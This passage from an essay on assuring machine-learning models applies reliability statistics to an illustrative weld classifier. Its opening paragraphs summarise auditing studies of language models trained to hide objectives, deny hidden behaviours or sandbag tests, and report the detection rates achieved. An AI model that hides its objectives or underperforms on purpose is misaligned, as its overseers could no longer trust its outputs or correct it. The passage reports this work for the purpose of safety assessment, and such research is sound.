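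Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Searching the training data by meaning and examining the model's internal activity were both key to success. The developers had used this task while building the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

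*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents could identify a model's hidden behaviour without seeing its training data. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit it. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best extra tool, which generated many different texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. On the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was 22.2 percent. The scoring was generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. However, the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stronger ones may do better. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark cannot show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none.

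Two smaller exercises did include benign models. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a person working with an auditing agent found three models trained for overt sabotage and flagged neither of two benign ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a team that tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately doing badly on tests. In Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the result, querying the models was not enough. The exercise involved one team and ten models, too few to establish a detection rate.

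Data review has also led to a change in a commercial model. Ye and colleagues report that a set of business-skills training data increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic discovered this effect only after releasing the model. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company left that part of the training out of the next version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 includes a training data review alongside behavioural audits, outside tests and analyses of the model's internal activity.

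### Tracing behaviour back to data

Data attribution tries to make that connection by calculation. Suppose the weld classifier wrongly clears a cracked test film $z$, and the assessors want to know which training films contributed. One training step on film $i$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell_i$, which changes the loss on $z$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_z \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

Training on film $i$ helped the classifier with film $z$ if the two sets of slopes point in similar directions, and harmed it if they point in opposite directions. Adding up these effects over the saved checkpoints gives each training film a score, and the assessors can start with the films that did the most harm. Some may show cracked welds that an inspector marked as sound.

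Influence functions estimate how the loss on $z$ would change if the firm had left film $i$ out of training altogether:

$$\Delta \ell_z \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell_z^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of training films and $H$ is a matrix that records how the slopes of the average loss change as the weights change. If a classifier had 25 million weights, for example, $H$ would have 625 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied such an approximation to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

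The formula also assumes that training ended at a single, well-defined minimum of the loss, which is not true of large networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in 2020 that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for neural networks, the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model better than it describes retraining without the film. Another method, called datamodels, avoids the formula by training many models on random subsets of the data to estimate how each item affects the results. Training 1,000 classifiers at ten hours each (illustrative figures) would take the weld firm more than a year on one machine.

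Attribution is therefore useful for finding data that may have caused a behaviour, but assessors should confirm its results by retraining several times with that data and several times without it. Attribution also can't begin until someone has noticed the bad behaviour. And if 10,000 number sequences each contribute a little to a model's preference for owls, reading the most influential ones would probably not explain anything.

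### Faults that need evidence from the model

| Possible fault | What the data and records can show | What has to come from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare harmful content in a huge corpus | An upper limit on its share | Tests for the behaviour it could cause |
| A trait inherited from another model | Which model generated the data, and whether it shares starting weights | A comparison with a model trained on similar data from a neutral source |
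| A broad change after narrow training | How narrow the data is, and whether it contains faulty code or bad advice | Tests on unrelated subjects before and after training |
| A hidden objective or implanted behaviour | Documents that describe it, or material of unknown origin | A search by auditors who also have the weights |
| Effects of unknown earlier training | Only what the later data could have added | Tests of the starting model as well as the finished one |

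For several of these faults, the developer should keep a copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning and ask both versions the same questions. Reviewers can use the data to choose some of the questions, since Li and colleagues found the most harm on questions close to the training material. They should also include questions on subjects far from that material and report each kind of behaviour separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour, and that a loss of ability can look like a change in values on common tests.

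If auditors with access to the model's weights and training data find no hidden objective, the developer still needs to know how often the same auditors would have found one that was there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for example, presents a promising way to expose hidden behaviour with light extra training, but gives no rates for missed behaviours or false alarms. Without such rates for models like the one under review, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

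## Combining the review with test results

Suppose the weld firm's reviewers find no serious fault in the training data, and the classifier then detects all 100 defects in the test set. (As before, the numbers for the weld classifier are illustrative.) To decide whether to install the classifier, the plant needs to know how much confidence the two results justify together.

### What the tests show alone

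Finding all 100 defects puts a 95 percent upper bound of just under 3 percent on the classifier's miss rate, by the rule used earlier for a clean sample of labels. To claim a miss rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, the firm would need to test the classifier on about 3,000 defective films with no misses. In the illustrative plant, 200 welds a year need repair, so collecting that many films would take 15 years.

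A single miss among the 100 would raise the bound to 4.7 percent. The firm could retrain the classifier until it found that defect too, but would then have a new classifier and have to start counting again. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same difficulty with ordinary software. After a repair, engineers cannot be sure the program is even as reliable as before unless they are sure the repair added no new fault. The only way to become sure seems to be another long run without a failure.

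Littlewood and Strigini studied how much reliability anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service. They calculated that someone with no prior opinion who watches a program run for $t$ hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing. Similarly, if every miss rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the weld classifier has about a 50 percent chance of detecting the next 100 defects after detecting 100 in a row.

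Removing faults during testing improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

For the most critical systems, the required testing time is impractically long. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail in only one of every billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

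The weld classifier does not need to be nearly that reliable, but its test films cannot support even a claim of 0.1 percent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that most of the confidence in a claim that goes far beyond the tests has to come from what people had good reason to believe beforehand. After only a thousand hours of testing, people could give a system an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they had believed almost as much before the test began. A data review might provide some of that earlier confidence.

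### Adding the review

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose that, before anyone looks, there is a 30 percent chance that the weld data has a serious fault, such as a type of crack that inspectors labelled as sound. If there is a fault, the reviewers have an 80 percent chance of finding it. If there is none, they have a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. After a clean review, the chance of a fault is

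$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean review}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 percent. If the reviewers share the developers' assumptions and would find only 30 percent of serious faults, the same clean report leaves the chance at 25 percent, hardly lower than before.

If a classifier trained on faulty data misses 5 percent of defects and one trained on sound data misses 0.5 percent, the first has a 0.6 percent chance of detecting all 100 defects in a test, and the second has a 61 percent chance. A perfect test result is therefore about 100 times as likely without the fault, and it lowers the chance of a fault from 9 percent after the review to about 0.1 percent. Most of the total reduction comes from the tests, which would have lowered the chance from 30 percent to 0.4 percent without any review.

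That calculation assumes a reliable test set. If the same inspectors labelled the same type of crack as sound in the test films, the test would count the classifier's misses as correct answers. A perfect result would then be equally likely with or without the fault, so the test would add no evidence to the review, and the chance of a fault would stay at 9 percent.

In practice, the firm will not know whether its test set shares the fault. The table shows the chance of a serious fault after 100 clean tests, with and without a clean review.

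| If there is a fault, chance that the test set shares it | Tests only | Tests and reviewers who find 80% of faults | Tests and reviewers who find 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 18% | 4.6% | 14% |
| 100% | 30% | 8.7% | 25% |

Even a 10 percent chance of a shared fault raises the final doubt about tenfold, and more tests from the same source would barely help. In the second row, with the better reviewers, the chance of a fault is 1.0 percent after 100 clean tests, and more tests could never bring it below 0.9 percent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the same observation about ordinary software, where faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the testers can trust the equipment and the answers they compare the results with.

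The firm can measure some of these inputs. To estimate the share of faults the reviewers find, it could give them 20 copies of the data, each with a different planted fault. If they found 16, the estimate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 56 to 94 percent. The chance of a fault after a clean review would then be between about 3 and 17 percent, so a trial of this size gives only a rough answer. The estimate may also be too high, because people tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know about.

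The 30 percent starting figure is harder to justify. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four of the 12 papers on civil war that they could check, but those were academic papers, and leakage is only one kind of fault. A clean review by the better reviewers would leave a 2 percent chance of a fault if the starting figure were 10 percent, and a 25 percent chance if it were 60 percent. The assessors should report the result for several starting figures, so that readers who disagree with one can use another.

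### Checks that fail together

The table also assumes that reviewers find the faults the test set shares as often as they find others, which is probably untrue. An outside radiographer might also overlook a faint type of crack that the firm's inspectors overlooked in both sets. Suppose the reviewers still find 80 percent of all serious faults but only 30 percent of those that the test set shares. With a 10 percent chance of sharing, the final chance of a fault is 3.3 percent instead of 1.0 percent (again with illustrative numbers).

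In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the versions give. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently, and so would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference version.

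Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

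Similar training does not seem to explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. They note that the programs were short and that the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of the critics of misstating what the experiment had done. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result.

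Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that a second version brings some gain in reliability. Interest in N-version programming has returned now that language models write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If a firm had several copies of one AI model review its data, however, the copies would probably overlook many of the same faults.

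Littlewood and Strigini explain how separate versions can fail together even if their authors share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too. The same argument works for reviewers. Let $h$ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault. For two reviewers who work separately, the average chance that both miss a fault is

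$$E[h^2] = E[h]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(h)$$

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are independent, and the second grows with the differences in difficulty between faults. Suppose reviewers miss 5 percent of the easy faults and 80 percent of the hard ones, and that one fault in five is hard. Each reviewer then misses 20 percent overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4 percent of faults, but the formula gives 13 percent. A second clean review would therefore lower the chance of a fault in the weld data from 8.7 percent to 6.4 percent, rather than to 2.1 percent. The firm would probably learn more from a different kind of check, such as cutting open a few welds, than from another person reading the same films.

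### When good news lowers confidence

Different kinds of evidence can also fail together. British nuclear regulators ask for two separate justifications, or legs. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much a second leg can add to confidence that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leg was a long test without failures, and the other was a successful formal check of the program against its specification.

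The specification could be wrong, and so could the method for judging test answers. These doubts are related because people who misunderstand what the system should do are likely to make the same mistake in both. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, which is reasonably plausible, adding a second leg of the argument reduced the remaining doubt to a third of its earlier level. In other examples, a second leg that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

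An example with the weld classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the reviewers and the testers both rely on the firm's written definition of a defect, and there is a 10 percent chance that this definition wrongly omits a dangerous type of crack. If the definition is wrong, neither the review nor the tests can find a problem, and there is a 50 percent chance that the classifier is unacceptable. If the definition is right, that chance is 10 percent, and the review and the tests work as before. These numbers are also illustrative. After 100 clean tests, the chance that the classifier is unacceptable is 8.5 percent, and after a clean review as well, it rises to 9.2 percent.

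The clean report slightly raises the chance that the definition is wrong, because a review of a good data set would still have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, whereas a review based on a wrong definition always comes out clean. By this stage, a wrong definition is almost the only remaining concern. Before anyone reads films or runs tests, the assessors should therefore ask someone outside the firm, such as a welding engineer who has investigated failures, to check the definition that both depend on.

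### Conservative Bayesian inference

The first example gave the classifier only two possible miss rates, 0.5 percent and 5 percent, and the result depends heavily on the second. If the data fault raised the miss rate only to 1 percent, a classifier with the fault would often pass 100 tests. Passing them would then lower the chance of a fault from 8.7 percent to 5.4 percent, rather than to 0.1 percent. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible miss rate before the tests begin, and nobody can justify all of those probabilities.

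Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessors. They state only what they can defend, such as 91 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.5 percent. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer after the tests, so the true answer can't be worse if the statement is right.

Suppose the assessors have confidence $\theta$ that the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and want to claim that it is at most some larger value $c$. After $n$ tests without a miss, the lowest confidence in the claim that fits their statement is

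$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-c)^n}$$

In the worst case, all of the probability $\theta$ lies exactly at $\varepsilon$, where a good classifier is most likely to have failed a test. The remaining probability lies just above $c$, where a classifier that doesn't meet the claim is most likely to have passed every test.

The table applies the formula to 100 clean tests on weld films, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 percent. The first column of results comes from an ordinary calculation that treats every miss rate as equally likely before the tests. For the other two columns, we assume for now that a classifier trained on sound data never misses more than 0.5 percent, so $\theta$ is the chance that the data has no serious fault. This chance is 70 percent before the review and 91 percent after it. All the figures are illustrative.

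| Claim: the miss rate is at most | Every miss rate equally likely | No review, $\theta$ = 70% | Clean review, $\theta$ = 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 70% | 91% |
| 1% | 64% | 79% | 94% |
| 2% | 87% | 91% | 98% |
| 3% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

The review makes the most difference to the strict claims, for which the tests provide the weakest evidence. In the top row, the tests add no confidence under the conservative method, because a classifier just inside the limit is no more likely to pass them than one just outside it.

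Adelard's 2021 report for ONR recommends the method for learned models because testing alone would often take too long. The starting confidence would come from knowledge of how the developers built the system. Adelard considers this compatible with British nuclear principles, which allow licensees to use comparable past cases when reliability data is unavailable.

A data review can support only part of the starting confidence. The 91 percent is the chance that the data has no serious fault, but in the retraining example two of the ten runs on the same data were bad at finding cracks in thick steel. Evidence for how often sound data leads to a miss rate of 0.5 percent or less has to come from trained models. If that happened only 80 percent of the time, $\theta$ would be $0.91 \times 0.8$, or 73 percent, and confidence in the 1 percent claim would be 82 percent instead of 94 percent.

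In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose getting the starting estimate from the finished classifier. They measure how often it gives wrong answers close to known inputs, and weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs in use. Data reviewers could check those weights. If the firm assumed that thick steel makes up 5 percent of production but the true share is 20 percent, the estimate would give far too little weight to failures on thick steel.

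### Whether data evidence belongs in a failure rate

Engineers disagree about whether a review of the data or the development process should affect the estimated failure rate at all. Those who accept only measurements of the product can argue that a process's track record proves little. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, $(n+1)/(n+2)$ with $n = 10$, gives someone with no prior opinion an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed next time, and so an 8 percent chance that it will fail. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and most methods have no such record. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development measurements, such as the rate at which developers find defects, because the available methods did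 not give trustworthy results.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) apply a similar rule to a learned stop-sign detector. They agree that careful construction is necessary, but they leave it out of the numerical argument because it does not show how often the remaining faults will cause failures. In their example, the detector may miss at most 0.2 percent of stop signs without warning the car, and they want 99.99 percent confidence that it meets this limit. With 100,000 test images, it has to miss fewer than 149.

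Yet Kläs and colleagues do include some facts about the data in the calculation. They estimate how often the car will leave the conditions that the test images represent, for example by crossing a border, and assume that the detector fails every time it does. If this happens for 0.05 percent of inputs, the detector may miss only 0.15 percent of signs within those conditions. By the same calculation, the number of misses allowed in the test falls to about 105. They also want the calculation to account for wrong labels in the test set.

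Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, is more willing to combine different kinds of evidence. A measured failure rate is usually not enough, because failures of learned models cluster around particular conditions and nobody knows exactly how often those conditions will occur. Burton wants developers to support the rate with evidence about the model's weaknesses, their causes, and the safeguards that operate during use.

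The argument is older than machine learning. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that some practitioners they respected opposed assigning any probability to design faults, believing that it encouraged self-delusion. Others argued that regulators were right to approve software without a demonstration that it met the required failure rates, since none was possible. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups, arguing that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is claiming that it makes accidents less likely, which is a claim about probability. They suggested treating good practice as evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

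The suggestion works well for particular faults in a learned classifier's data, although nobody expects the classifier itself to be perfect. It can be entirely true that no weld appears in both the training and the test set, and reviewers can say how likely they think that is. They can't work out from the films how many defects the classifier would miss if the sets did overlap. The firm could measure that by planting the fault, retraining several times and testing each version on films with carefully checked labels. Supporters of product evidence are therefore right that miss rates must come from testing. They go too far if they ignore the review, because test results depend on labels and films that somebody has to check.

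### Writing the finding

The assessors' report should be usable both by readers who accept only test results and by readers who also give credit to the review. The simplest way to do this is to state the confidence supported by the tests alone separately from the confidence supported by the tests and review together. Littlewood and Wright treat every argument as supporting many pairs of claim and confidence, with less confidence in stricter claims, so neither a claim nor its confidence level means much without the other.

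For the invented weld classifier, a finding might look like this (with illustrative numbers):

| Part | What the assessors write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier file with the recorded hash misses fewer than 3 percent of films that show a defect needing repair. |
| Confidence | 95 percent from 100 defective test films with no misses. 99 percent for a reader who also accepts the starting confidence of 91 percent, which rests partly on the data review. |
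| Assumptions | The test films resemble the plant's films, their labels are right, and the firm's definition of a defect is complete. |
| Not examined | The photographs that trained the downloaded network, and pores in the thickest steel, for which there were no test films. |
| What would void it | Retraining, a new scanner, a new type of steel, a weld that turns up in both the training and the test set, or two missed defects in a year's rereading of cleared films. |

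The claim has to name one trained model file, because another training run could produce a classifier with different weaknesses. It also has to state which inputs it covers. Burton recommends stating a safety requirement as a guarantee that applies whenever certain assumptions about the input hold. The weld classifier's guarantee would apply to films within the stated ranges of thickness and exposure, and someone would have to keep other films from reaching the classifier.

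The assessors should say how likely they think each listed assumption is to hold. To include this in the overall confidence, Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously assuming the worst whenever an assumption fails. If the assessors are 90 percent sure that all three assumptions in the table hold, the 95 percent confidence from the tests becomes $0.95 \times 0.9$, or 85.5 percent. The weakest assumption may then matter more than the size of the test set. With ten times as many defective films and no misses, the assessors could be almost certain of the 3 percent claim if the assumptions hold, but their overall confidence could still not exceed 90 percent.

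The section on matters not examined helps keep readers from assuming too much. A reader told that reviewers checked "the data" may think this includes the data used to train the downloaded network. If the assessors asked for those records and could not get them, they should say so, because a reader may judge a supplier's refusal differently from a lack of time.

The last entry in the table comes from a calculation. If the classifier misses no more than 3 percent of 200 defects a year, it clears at most about six defective films. A radiographer who rereads one cleared film in 20 would then find 0.3 defective films a year on average, with only about a 4 percent chance of finding two or more in a year. Two such discoveries in a year would therefore be a good reason to withdraw the finding. A year without any would be very weak evidence that the classifier meets the limit, because even if it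 missed 10 percent of defects, there would be about a 37 percent chance that the rereading found none of them. The finding should also name the person responsible for the rereading and for reporting changes to the scanner, the steel or the classifier file. Otherwise the plant could keep relying on the finding long after it stopped being valid.
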